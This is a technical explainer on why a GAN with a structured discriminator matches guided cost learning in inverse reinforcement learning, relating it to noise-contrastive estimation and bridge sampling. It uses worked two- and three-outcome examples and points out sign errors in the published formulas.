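Statisticians have long studied the same kind of equation in bridge sampling, which estimates the ratio of two normalising constants using samples from both distributions. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) describes an early version, Bennett's acceptance-ratio method, which physicists used to compare the free energies of two states. *Estimation of ratios of normalizing constants using stochastic approximation* (2024) dates that work to 1976. It explains that the most accurate bridge estimate depends on the unknown ratio, so practitioners have to find it iteratively,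 and that a form of logistic regression gives the same solution.

In bridge sampling, the variance of even the best estimate of Z grows without limit as the overlap between the two distributions shrinks toward zero. In a GAN, the overlap is very small when the generator is so poor that the discriminator can separate generated samples from the data almost perfectly. Many different values of Z then fit about equally well.

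Another source of error in the GAN setting is that bridge sampling assumes one set of samples comes from p_θ, but the demonstrations come from p. When p_θ differs from p, μ̃ is not the true density of the mixture, and the estimate of Z can be wrong even with unlimited samples. This error vanishes once p_θ equals p. In the example, if the generator's proportions were (0.2, 0.8) instead of (0.5, 0.5), the minimising Z at θ = 0 would be 2.5, although the partition function is 2.

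### The gradient of the cost

The cost also appears in two places in the discriminator's loss, in 𝔼_p[c_θ] and inside μ̃. With Z fixed, the derivative of μ̃ with respect to θ is −½p_θ∇c_θ, so

∇L(D_θ) = 𝔼_p[∇c_θ] − 𝔼_μ[(p_θ/μ̃) ∇c_θ]

The minimising Z changes with θ, but this does not affect the gradient. The loss is flat in Z at that point, so a small change in Z makes no first-order difference to the loss.

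Guided cost learning has a different loss:

L_cost(θ) = 𝔼_p[c_θ] + log 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ)/μ̃]

Differentiating it with μ̃ held constant gives

∇L_cost = 𝔼_p[∇c_θ] − 𝔼_μ[(exp(−c_θ)/μ̃) ∇c_θ] / 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ)/μ̃]

The denominator of the last term is the importance-sampling estimate of Z. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss equals this denominator. Since exp(−c_θ)/Z is p_θ, substituting this Z for the denominator makes the two gradients identical.

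In the example, only the second outcome's cost depends on θ, and its derivative is 1. The second outcome makes up 0.2 of the data and 0.35 of the mixture. At θ = 0 and Z = 2, p_θ/μ̃ is 1, so the discriminator's gradient is 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15. For guided cost learning, exp(−c_θ)/μ̃ is 2, so the gradient is 0.2 − (0.35 × 2)/2 = −0.15. Both gradients are half the size of the exact likelihood gradient, −0.30. Gradient descent therefore raises θ, which increases the second outcome's cost.

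| | θ = 0 | θ = log 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model p_θ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Z that minimises the discriminator's loss | 2 | 1.25 |
| Discriminator's outputs | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.62, 0.29 |
| Gradient of the discriminator's loss | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gradient of guided cost learning's loss | −0.15 | 0 |

The gradients match only when Z minimizes the discriminator's loss. If Z were still 1 when θ is 0, the discriminator's gradient would be −0.27, while guided cost learning's would remain −0.15, because guided cost learning divides by the sum of its weights and the discriminator divides by Z. Also, the proof equates the gradients, not the losses. At θ = 0, the discriminator's loss is 1.39 and guided cost learning's is 0.69.

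Holding μ̃ constant needs justification because μ̃ contains p_θ and so depends on θ. Finn and colleagues point out that μ̃ serves only as an importance weight in an estimate of Z. It corrects for the distribution the samples were drawn from, which stays the same when the cost is changed afterwards. If a program also differentiated through μ̃, with Z fixed at 2, the gradient in the example would be +0.025 instead of −0.15. Gradient descent would then lower θ, moving it away from log 4.

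The discriminator's loss requires no special treatment of this kind. A program differentiates through μ̃ in the ordinary way, and this is where the second term of its gradient comes from. Splitting the mixture into its two halves shows how that gradient works as a classifier's update:

∇L(D_θ) = 𝔼_p[(1 − D_θ) ∇c_θ] − 𝔼_q[D_θ ∇c_θ]

Gradient descent lowers the cost of demonstrations and raises the cost of samples, most strongly where the discriminator misclassifies them. In the example, the gradient is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5, which is again −0.15.

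The mixture also limits each importance weight, p_θ/μ̃, to at most 2, because the weight equals 2D_θ and D_θ is at most 1. This limit depends on using p_θ to estimate the density of the demonstrations, and that estimate may be poor early in training.

*rePIRL* (2026) makes the same argument for a method that learns rewards for a language model's reasoning. Its proof uses the same mixture to equate a reward-learning gradient with a discriminator's gradient, but has a reward in place of the negative cost.

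### The generator's loss

The remaining part of the proof concerns the generator, and it is shorter. Finn and colleagues use the sum of the two standard generator losses:

L_generator(q) = 𝔼_q[log(1 − D_θ)] + 𝔼_q[−log D_θ]

This sum is the negative of the log-odds, which for the structured discriminator gives

L_generator(q) = 𝔼_q[log q − log p_θ]

= 𝔼_q[c_θ] + 𝔼_q[log q] + log Z

= L_sampler(q) + log Z

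The partition function estimate Z is a parameter of the discriminator and stays fixed during the generator's update, so the generator minimises the same quantity, up to a constant, as the policy in guided cost learning.

This result requires the sum of the two losses. The minimax loss alone equals 𝔼_q[log q − log(p_θ + q)], and the non-saturating loss alone equals 𝔼_q[log(p_θ + q) − log p_θ]. Each contains log(p_θ + q), which does not appear in the policy's loss. A GAN that trains its generator on only one of these losses does not perform guided cost learning's policy update, even if its discriminator has the structured form.

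Once the cost in the example reaches log 4, with Z = 1.25, the generator's original proportions of (0.5, 0.5) give an expected cost of 0.693 and an entropy of 0.693. These cancel, leaving a loss of log Z, or 0.223. If the generator switches to (0.8, 0.2), its expected cost is 0.277 and its entropy is 0.500, so the loss is 0.277 − 0.500 + 0.223 = 0. This is the lowest possible value, so the generator minimizes its loss by matching the data.

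The log q inside the discriminator has to stay up to date as the generator changes. If a program kept using the original density of 0.5 for both outcomes, the generator would receive no penalty for becoming less random, and it would minimize its loss by producing the first outcome every time. With the current density, always producing the first outcome has a loss of 0.223, no better than the original generator's.

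When the generator matches the data, the structured discriminator outputs 1/2 for both outcomes, as an ordinary discriminator does. But its cost function still assigns the two outcomes costs that differ by log 4, which shows that the first is four times as likely as the second.

### Why this might stabilise training

Finn and colleagues suggest that the structured form may make GAN training significantly more stable, because the best cost does not depend on the generator. The discriminator is optimal when exp(−c_θ)/Z equals the data density p, whatever the generator's density q, so the learned cost does not become obsolete when the generator changes between rounds.

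A discriminator's best outputs change as the generator improves. When the generator in the example produces the outcomes in proportions (0.5, 0.5), the best outputs are 0.62 and 0.29. After it improves to (0.8, 0.2), both are 0.50. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the new outputs, but in the structured discriminator the change comes entirely from the log q term, which the program supplies. The learned numbers, θ = log 4 and Z = 1.25, therefore stay the same.

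This argument applies only to the end of training. Before the cost is correct, its gradient depends on the generator. At θ = 0, the gradient is −0.15 for a generator with proportions (0.5, 0.5) and −0.13 for one with proportions (0.2, 0.8). A poor generator can also make the estimate of Z unreliable, and errors in the density would directly affect the cost. Finn and colleagues present stability as a possibility, but their paper does not test it experimentally.

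### Sign errors in the published formulas

Several formulas in version 3 of the paper have signs that are inconsistent with its own definitions, so anyone who implements the method should check them. The proof in section 3 has the correct signs. That section calls log Z the bias of the sigmoid, when it is strictly −log Z, but this matters little because the network learns the bias.

The more serious errors are in section 4, which applies the result to energy-based models. Equation 1 of the paper defines p_θ as exp(−E_θ)/Z, so the negative log-likelihood must be

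L_energy(θ) = 𝔼_p[E_θ(x)] + log Z

The printed loss has a minus sign in front of both terms. Minimising it would raise the energy of the data and make them less probable. The same section gives the discriminator as σ(E_θ(x) − log q(x)), with a trainable bias inside the sigmoid. The correct expression is

D_θ(x) = σ(−E_θ(x) − log q(x) − log Z)

With the printed sigmoid, a discriminator trained on the usual cross-entropy loss would learn the negative of the energy. In the two-outcome example, the second outcome's energy would be log 4 lower than the first's. The generator is trained to lower energy and raise entropy, so it would settle on proportions of (0.2, 0.8), the reverse of the data. Section 4 also gives the generator's loss as the discriminator's log-odds, but under the definition in section 2.1 it is the negative of the log-odds.

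Fu and colleagues make a similar error in their paper's background section, where they give the policy's reward as log(1 − D) − log D. This is the generator's loss. With the cost at log 4 and the generator at (0.5, 0.5), this formula gives a reward of −0.47 for the common outcome and +0.92 for the rare one. Their algorithm and appendix use the correct reward, log D − log(1 − D).

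## Is the discriminator's cost update the same as maximum likelihood?

The discriminator and maximum likelihood arrive at the same cost if the model can represent the data distribution exactly, but their updates usually differ. If the model can't, the final costs can differ too. The 2016 proof matches the discriminator's update to that of guided cost learning, which only estimates the likelihood gradient. In the two-outcome example at θ = 0, the exact gradient is −0.30, while the discriminator and guided cost learning both give −0.15. The structured discriminator is the classifier from an older method, noise-contrastive estimation, so statisticians had worked out much of the relevant theory before 2016.

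### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) fits an unnormalised model by using it as a classifier. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed drawing noise from a known distribution q and training a logistic classifier to tell the data from the noise. The input to the classifier's sigmoid is log p_θ(x) − log q(x). Since q is known, the classifier can only improve by making p_θ a better model of the data.

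The longer journal version, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012), writes the model as log p_θ(x) = −E_θ(x) + c and trains the number c along with θ. After training, c is an estimate of −log Z. With ν noise samples for every data point, the classifier's output is

D(x) = p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + ν q(x))

With ν = 1, this is the structured discriminator, and the loss is the same cross-entropy. The generator supplies the noise, and c is the sigmoid's trainable bias.

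Maximum likelihood can't treat Z as a free parameter in this way. Raising c by 1 makes every data point 2.7 times as probable and lowers the likelihood loss by 1, so an optimiser would raise c without limit. The classification loss has a minimum because a larger c also raises the probability that the classifier assigns to noise being data. If p_θ, p and q are all equal, every output is 1/2 and the loss is 1.386. Multiplying p_θ by ten then raises every output to 0.91 and the loss to 2.49.

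Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that θ and c converge to their correct values as the numbers of data points and noise samples grow. The theorem assumes that the model is well-specified, meaning that some θ reproduces the data distribution exactly. It also requires the noise to have positive density wherever the data do, and two technical conditions similar to those for maximum likelihood.

The condition on the noise matters when the generator ignores part of the data. If q(x) is zero, the discriminator outputs 1 at x regardless of the cost, so training gives no information about the cost at x. In the two-outcome example, a generator that only produced the first outcome would leave θ undetermined.

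A single trainable c is enough only when there is a single partition function. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a conditional model, which describes outputs y given an input x, has a different partition function for every x. A robot that starts from several positions has the same problem, because each starting position allows a different set of trajectories. A ranking version of NCE avoids this by training the model to identify the real item in a small set. Any constant in the energy then cancels, so the model learns the energy without Z.

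### What the 2016 paper adds

Finn and colleagues do not cite NCE, although their discriminator has the same form. Their main addition is to draw the noise from a policy that trains on the current cost, as guided cost learning does, so the noise distribution follows the model as training improves the model. NCE normally uses a noise distribution chosen before training. *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) gives the common example of a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data.

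Gutmann and Hyvärinen had already suggested in 2010 that the noise could be improved during the procedure, by fitting a preliminary model and using it as the noise for a better one. The 2016 paper updates the noise source continuously and gives it its own loss. It also shows that a robot-learning algorithm, developed for a different purpose, was already doing nearly the same thing. In that setting the noise source is useful in itself, because it is a policy that can perform the task. Ordinary NCE produces a density model but no quick way to sample from it.

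### Self-contrastive estimation and the factor of one half

A well-trained generator closely matches the current model. In *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, Goodfellow (2014) analysed the ideal case, where the match is exact, and called it self-contrastive estimation. After every update, the program copies the model and uses the frozen copy as the noise distribution for the next update. Goodfellow proved that the expected gradient of the classifier's objective is then exactly half the maximum-likelihood gradient.

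For the structured discriminator, this follows from the gradient in its classifier form:

∇L(D_θ) = 𝔼_p[(1 − D_θ) ∇c_θ] − 𝔼_q[D_θ ∇c_θ]

If q equals p_θ, with Z at the true partition function, D_θ is 1/2 everywhere. This Z also minimises the discriminator's loss, because the average output is 1/2. Substituting 1/2 for D_θ gives

∇L(D_θ) = ½ (𝔼_p[∇c_θ] − 𝔼_pθ[∇c_θ])

The expression in brackets is the exact likelihood gradient. The two-outcome example meets the condition at θ = 0, where the model and the generator both have proportions (0.5, 0.5), so the discriminator's gradient is −0.15 instead of −0.30. Doubling the discriminator's learning rate would make the two updates identical.

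Freezing the copy is essential. If the program also differentiated through the noise density, D_θ would be 1/2 for every θ and the gradient would be zero. A GAN meets this requirement automatically, because the generator has its own parameters and the discriminator's update does not change them.

Goodfellow stresses that the gradients match but the objectives do not. Maximum likelihood has one objective throughout training, whereas self-contrastive estimation constructs a new one at every step. The discriminator's loss starts at 1.386 under each new objective, because no discriminator can distinguish the model from an exact copy of itself. The loss therefore can't show whether the model is improving, even if the model gets closer to the data at every step.

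The factor is one half because the data and the noise contribute the same number of samples. With ν noise samples per data point, the discriminator's output is 1/(1 + ν) when the generator matches the model, and the gradient is ν/(1 + ν) times the exact gradient. With ν = 10, the gradient in the example would be −0.27.

Goodfellow's result applies to the model inside the discriminator, not to the generator. To follow the likelihood gradient, a generator would need a loss of −p(x)/q(x) on each sample, and no standard GAN loss has this form. An optimal discriminator could be used to compute the ratio, but an untrained generator almost never produces samples where the ratio is large, so the gradient estimates would have very high variance.

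### Why the gradient is too small

The missing half comes from the density the formula uses for the demonstrations. Guided cost learning estimates the average under the model from a mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, and the GAN form computes that mixture's density using p_θ instead of the true demonstration density p.

At θ = 0 in the example, the second outcome makes up 0.35 of the mixture, but the formula with p_θ gives it a density of 0.5. The estimated average over the model is therefore 0.35 instead of 0.5. This estimate is halfway between the outcome's proportions in the data (0.2) and in the model (0.5), so subtracting it from the data proportion gives half the true difference.

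| Density used for the demonstrations | Estimated average over the model | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| True density p | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Current model p_θ | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| No demonstrations in the sample | 0.50 | −0.30 |

Leaving out the demonstrations also gives the exact gradient on average and doesn't require p, but it brings back the very large importance weights that the demonstrations are included to prevent.

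The discriminator's gradient is half the exact gradient only if the generator matches the model. At θ = 0, a generator that matches the data perfectly, with proportions (0.8, 0.2), gives −0.10. When a cost has many parameters, the gradient's direction can change as well as its size, because the factor 1 − D_θ varies between points. Adjusting the learning rate can't correct a change in direction.

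The final answer in the two-outcome example is still correct, because the gradient at θ = log 4 is zero for every generator that produces both outcomes.

### Is the estimate of Z unbiased?

Finn and colleagues write that the generator's density makes an "unbiased" estimate of the partition function possible, without any assumptions about the generator. They contrast this with an earlier energy-based model by Kim and Bengio, which used no importance weights and estimated the partition function correctly only if the generator sampled correctly from the model. The estimate in the 2016 paper has the expected value

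𝔼_μ[exp(−E_θ(x)) / (½p̃(x) + ½q(x))] = ∫ exp(−E_θ(x)) · (p(x) + q(x)) / (p̃(x) + q(x)) dx

where p̃ is the density that the formula uses for the data. If p̃ equals p, the fraction is 1 and the integral is exactly Z. If p̃ is only an approximation, the integral is generally wrong. Finn and colleagues themselves describe p̃ as a rough estimate, so the word "unbiased" is too strong for their method as they would use it.

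In the two-outcome example at θ = 0, with a generator at (0.2, 0.8), using the data distribution p gives an estimate of 2 for Z, which is correct, while using the normalised model instead gives 2.20. The discriminator's estimate converges to 2.5, which is further off, because the GAN form also uses that estimate of Z inside p_θ.

Finn and colleagues state that their procedure is consistent even if the generator can't reproduce the data distribution. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's theorem supports this when the model is well specified and the generator covers the data.

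Even with an unbiased estimate of Z, guided cost learning's estimate of log Z is too low on average. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026), an analysis of losses for classification with many classes, uses a standard approximation for the bias of a function of an average. The bias is about half the function's second derivative times the variance of the average. For the logarithm, this gives

bias of log Ẑ ≈ −Var(Ẑ) / (2Z²)

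where Ẑ is the estimate of Z from one batch. In the earlier example with costs 0, 1 and 2, the sampler with proportions (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) gives a bias of only −0.016 for a batch of five. The approximation fails for the poor sampler that chooses A 1% of the time, because its estimates vary too widely. A direct calculation for batches of ten gives an average log Ẑ about 0.8 below the correct value of 0.41.

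The gradient has a related bias because guided cost learning divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. In a batch of one sample, the normalised weight is always 1. The average over many such batches is therefore the average under the policy, whatever the model is.

The discriminator's loss has no bias of this kind because it is an average over data plus an average over noise, with no logarithm of an average. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* gives a curvature bias of zero for NCE. For fixed θ and Z, even a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of the discriminator's gradient. That gradient still differs from the likelihood gradient for the reason given in the previous section.

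Guided cost learning's loss also has a precedent in statistics. In 1994, Geyer proposed Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, which maximises a likelihood using an importance-sampling estimate of Z. Riou-Durand and Chopin (2018) compared this method with noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) in *Noise contrastive estimation: asymptotics, comparison with MC-MLE*. NCE performs better, according to Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*. This suggests that NCE's classifier can be the better estimator, but the comparison covers only fixed samplers, not one that trains on the cost.

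### When the model cannot fit the data

The final answers can differ when the model is misspecified, meaning no θ reproduces the data. Suppose three outcomes occur in the data with proportions p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the cost function has to give outcomes 2 and 3 the same cost. Maximum likelihood then splits their combined probability equally and gives (0.7, 0.15, 0.15).

Let the generator's proportions be q = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and write b for the value that the discriminator's model gives to both outcome 2 and outcome 3. Outcome 1 has its own cost and Z is free, so the model can fit 0.7 exactly. At the minimum of the loss, b satisfies

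0.7/(b + 0.7) · (0.2 − b) + 0.1/(b + 0.1) · (0.1 − b) = 0

Each term is the model's error on one outcome, weighted by 1 − D. The positive solution is b = 0.168. Outcome 2 has a weight of 0.81 and outcome 3 a weight of 0.37, because the generator produces outcome 2 far more often. The solution is therefore closer to 0.2, the true proportion of outcome 2, than to 0.1.

The fitted values (0.7, 0.168, 0.168) add up to 1.037 because the trained Z is about 3.5% below the true partition function. *Information criteria for non-normalized models* notes that NCE's final estimate is not normalised in general. Dividing by 1.037 gives a proper distribution, (0.675, 0.162, 0.162), but this is still not the maximum-likelihood estimate.

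The answer also depends on the generator:

| Generator's proportions | Fitted values | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.168, 0.168 | 1.037 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.134, 0.134 | 0.968 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (same as the data) | 0.7, 0.159, 0.159 | 1.018 |
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 (same as the maximum-likelihood model) | 0.7, 0.150, 0.150 | 1.000 |

This limits Finn and colleagues' stability argument, because the best cost is independent of the generator only if the model can fit the data. In this example, the best cost changes whenever the generator shifts probability between outcomes 2 and 3.

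The last row of the table shows that the error disappears if the generator matches the model distribution p_θ, which gives outcomes 2 and 3 equal probability. A sufficiently flexible generator does this when it minimises its loss. The discriminator's gradient is then half the likelihood gradient, so both are zero at the same cost. A fully converged GAN with a structured discriminator therefore reaches the maximum-likelihood answer even with a misspecified cost. Some error remains if the generator is too simple or has not trained for long enough.

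The error has little effect in this example. The forward KL divergence from the data is 0.018 for the normalised discriminator model and 0.017 for the maximum-likelihood model. The error could be larger when a generator misses whole regions of the data.

Misspecification is common in practice. Shen, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of f-divergence GAN*, argue that the data in most GAN applications are so complex that hardly any setting of the generator could match them. They found a similar pattern for generators, in which GANs that minimise different divergences agree asymptotically (as the sample grows without limit) if the generator is well-specified, and converge to different answers if it is not.

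### How the choice of noise affects learning

An estimator that is correct in the limit is of little use if training can't reach the correct answer. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) examines why NCE performs badly when the noise is very different from the data. It considers a simple problem, estimating the mean of a one-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1, using noise of the same shape centred a distance R away.

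Liu and colleagues average the two halves of the cross-entropy instead of adding them, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, if the model starts at the noise distribution. The smallest possible loss is roughly exp(−R²/8), which is about 0.000004 when R is 10. The loss is extremely flat near the correct mean, and Liu and colleagues proved that gradient descent with standard step sizes needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with R. More data doesn't remove the flatness, because it is a property of the exact loss.

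A classifier can separate the two distributions almost perfectly by checking which side of the midpoint a sample falls on. With R equal to 10, only about one data point in 3.5 million falls on the noise side. The weight 1 − D is close to zero for nearly all the others, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Much the same happens in a new GAN when the generator produces random output and the discriminator detects every fake.

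Liu and colleagues propose normalised gradient descent, which rescales every gradient to length one so that flat regions no longer produce tiny steps. They proved that this is enough for the normal-mean problem. They also propose eNCE, which replaces the logarithmic loss with an exponential one. With normalised gradients, eNCE needs only polynomially many steps for distributions in a given exponential family, a class that includes the normal distribution, under some regularity conditions. In experiments on synthetic data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, normalised gradients worked about equally well with either loss and better than ordinary gradient descent. The guarantees do not cover neural network costs.

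The other remedy is to move the noise closer to the data, as a GAN does through its generator. Xu (2022), in *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models*, instead used a frozen copy of the model as the noise, as in self-contrastive estimation, and replaced the copy at regular intervals. In tests on images of digits, objects and faces, shorter intervals tended to produce better samples. The method needs no separate generator, but Xu had to draw the noise by Langevin sampling, which brings back the slow Markov chains.

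Noise that resembles the data has statistical advantages. Gutmann and Hyvärinen showed that for a normalised model and noise equal to the data distribution, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood, where ν is the ratio of noise samples to data points. The variance is twice as large when ν is 1, but only 1.1 times as large when ν is 10. They advise choosing noise that is easy to sample, has a known density and resembles the data in some respect, and using as much of it as the computer can handle.

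However, noise with the same distribution as the data does not give the smallest error. Chehab and colleagues computed which noise does, for a fixed total number of data points and noise samples. With equal numbers of each, the best normal noise for estimating the variance of a normal distribution has 3.84 times the variance of the data. The best noise for estimating the mean is centred some distance to one side of the data.

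They also derived the best noise of any shape for the limit in which almost all samples are noise. For a single parameter it is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · |∂ log p_θ(x)/∂θ|

with the derivative taken at the true θ. This puts noise where data are common and where a small change in the parameter has a large effect on the density. For the variance of a normal distribution, the best noise has zero density exactly one standard deviation from the mean, since a small change in variance leaves the density there unchanged. For the mean of a normal distribution, their formulas imply that the best noise removes 36% of the extra error that remains, relative to maximum likelihood, when the noise equals the data.

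The best proportion of noise also depends on which samples are scarce. If the noise equals the data distribution and the total number of samples is fixed, Chehab and colleagues proved that half of them should be noise. With the same total, using ten noise samples per data point would triple the mean squared error. For other noise distributions, the best proportion is usually below half. If only the number of data points is fixed, more noise always helps. Robot learning fits neither case well, because demonstrations are scarce and every policy sample requires a run of the robot.

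These results do not show that a GAN should train its generator to match a distribution other than the data's. Chehab and colleagues assumed normalised, well-specified models and mostly studied a single parameter. Their formula requires the derivative of the true log-density, which is unknown before fitting the model. A GAN's generator also has to produce realistic output, and the best noise for estimation would not be realistic. The theory also applies more directly to the structured discriminator than to an ordinary one, because NCE, like the structured discriminator, learns only p. *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators* (2026) still treats noise equal to the true distribution as ideal within its own framework, because it makes NCE's estimating equations proportional to those of maximum likelihood.

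Using more noise samples also reduces the error from misspecification. With ν noise samples per data point, the weight on each outcome's error is νq/(p_θ + νq), which approaches 1 as ν grows. In the three-outcome example with q = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), raising ν from 1 to 10 lowers the fitted value for outcomes 2 and 3 from 0.168 to 0.153, close to the maximum-likelihood value of 0.15. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024) proposes scaling up the magnitude of the noise "virtually", with little or no extra computation, to improve convergence.

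Recent work has not settled how to choose the noise. *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) reports that the choice is generally considered hard in practice and discusses conditional NCE, which generates each noise sample from a data point. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) perturbs both the data and the noise by several amounts and averages the losses. Larger perturbations make the two distributions overlap more, so the classifier can't use a shortcut to separate them.

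## What does the result assume about the generator, the training and the environment?

The equivalence proof requires a generator with a computable density, a generator loss that is the sum of the two standard losses, and a discriminator whose estimate of the partition function Z is up to date. Recovering the demonstrator's cost also requires that the discriminator be optimal in all its parameters and that the environment be deterministic. Finn and colleagues mention randomness in the environment only in a footnote, but it can make the learned cost badly wrong even with unlimited data.

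### The generator's density

The structured discriminator subtracts log q(x) from its log-odds, so a program must be able to compute the generator's density for real items as well as generated ones. An autoregressive model supplies the density as a product of conditional probabilities. A normalising flow, which turns noise z into an item x through an invertible function f, supplies it through the change-of-variables formula:

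log q(x) = log p_z(f⁻¹(x)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|

Here p_z is the density of the noise, and the determinant measures how much f⁻¹ stretches space around x. If f doubles a one-dimensional z, the density at x is half the density at the z it came from.

A standard image GAN has no formula for its generator's density. A typical generator starts from about 100 random numbers, while an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. The generator's outputs therefore lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space. Almost every real image lies off that surface, where the generator's density is zero. Adding a little noise to each output would give the generator a density everywhere, but computing it would mean integrating over every possible random input z.

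In control, a stochastic policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy doesn't work, because it puts all its probability on a single action. The demonstrations also have to include the actions, not only a video of the states, because the program needs the policy's probability for each action the demonstrator took.

Errors in the density pass directly into the cost. If the program's value of log q(x) is too high by some amount, the best discriminator's log p_θ(x) will be too high by the same amount. In the two-outcome example, the data have proportions (0.8, 0.2) and the generator (0.5, 0.5). If the program used (0.6, 0.4) for the generator, the fitted values of p_θ would be 0.96 and 0.16. Their ratio would be 6 instead of 4, so the cost difference would be 1.79 instead of 1.39.

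### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The probability of a trajectory depends on the environment as well as the policy. Write ρ(s₁) for the probability of the starting state, π(a|s) for the policy and T(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The policy then produces a trajectory with probability

q(τ) = ρ(s₁) ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

For a robot with unknown dynamics, nobody can compute T. The model of the demonstrations contains the same factors, however:

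p_θ(τ) = (1/Z) ρ(s₁) ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · exp(−c_θ(τ))

Dividing one by the other removes both ρ and T:

p_θ(τ)/q(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / (Z ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ))

D_θ(τ) = σ(−c_θ(τ) − log Z − Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ))

The discriminator therefore needs only the action probabilities. If the policy chose three successive actions, each with probability 0.5, the last term adds 2.08 to the log-odds, regardless of how likely the environment's responses were. The importance weights in guided cost learning and relative entropy IRL simplify in the same way.

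The cancellation requires the demonstrator and the policy to act in the same environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same assumption when they derive the likelihood gradient. If a demonstrator's gripper slips less often than the robot's, the true ratio p/q still contains a ratio of slipping probabilities, and the cost learned by the discriminator will include that difference.

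### The generator's loss

The sum of the minimax and non-saturating losses is the reverse KL divergence from the generator to p_θ, up to a constant. If the discriminator is optimal, so that p_θ equals p, the discriminator's loss is log 4 − 2 JSD(p, q), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the minimax loss has the same gradient as 2 JSD(p, q). The non-saturating loss is the sum minus the minimax loss, so its gradient is that of KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q).

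The table shows the three losses for the two-outcome example. The middle columns show how much higher the generator's loss is for producing the rare outcome than the common one, with the discriminator held fixed.

| Generator's loss | Generator at (0.5, 0.5) | Generator at (0.8, 0.2) | Divergence whose gradient it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.62 | 0 | 2 JSD(p, q) |
| Non-saturating | 0.77 | 0 | KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q) |
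| Sum | 1.39 | 0 | KL(q‖p) |

The choice of loss affects the path but not the destination, provided that the generator can match the data.

If the generator is too simple to match the target distribution, a GAN and guided cost learning can arrive at different policies. In the earlier example, the target has two peaks at −3 and +3, and the generator produces a single normal distribution. Reverse KL is lower for a narrow fit over one peak, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for a wide fit over both, at about 0.13 compared with 0.21 for the narrow fit. Training a GAN on the minimax loss could therefore lead to the wide fit, while guided cost learning would favor the narrow one.

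With the sum, a reinforcement learning algorithm can also treat log D − log(1 − D) as an ordinary reward, even when log q appears inside the discriminator. The average of ∇log q over the generator's own samples is zero, so differentiating through that term doesn't change the gradient on average.

### What an optimal discriminator is needed for

The two cost gradients match for any cost, provided Z is the best value for that cost. Finding this Z is easy because it is a single number that a program can solve for on every batch. The match doesn't require a large sample either, because the proof uses only averages, which can be taken over a finite batch with equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples.

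Recovering the true cost also requires the best θ, and may be impossible with finite data. Suppose there are only ten demonstrations in the two-outcome example. There is a 27% chance that nine of them show the common outcome, which makes the best θ log 9, or 2.20, instead of 1.39. There is an 11% chance that all ten do, in which case raising θ always lowers the loss, so the cost of the rare outcome grows without limit.

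With continuous trajectories the problem is worse, because no two are exactly alike. A flexible network can memorise the demonstrations, giving them a very low cost and everything else a very high one. The discriminator's loss then approaches zero, but the learned cost is little help in telling which new trajectories are good. Filling in log q does not prevent this, because the network's output can outweigh it. Guided cost learning can memorise in the same way, which is one reason its robot experiments needed extra penalties on the cost.

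### Does the alternating training converge?

Training alternates between a few steps on the discriminator and a few on the generator, and never runs either network to its optimum. Goodfellow pointed out in 2014 that the convergence proof for GANs applies only if the optimiser can adjust the two probability functions directly, which makes the problem convex. In practice the optimiser adjusts network parameters, and the problem is not convex. Maximum likelihood and ordinary NCE each have one fixed objective, so gradient methods at least settle at some critical point. In a GAN, each generator step lowers the loss against the current discriminator but may not lower it against the best one, so the two networks could oscillate indefinitely. Goodfellow suggested that this might explain poor results, but had no evidence that it was the cause.

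The structured discriminator removes one source of oscillation near the solution, because the correct cost doesn't depend on the generator if the cost function can fit the data. In the two-outcome example, with very small steps and equal learning rates, the error in the cost shrinks steadily and the generator follows. With an ordinary discriminator, each network keeps adjusting to the other, and the pair oscillates around the solution by smaller and smaller amounts as it converges. This supports Finn and colleagues' suggestion about stability, but the calculation covers only small errors in a very easy problem.

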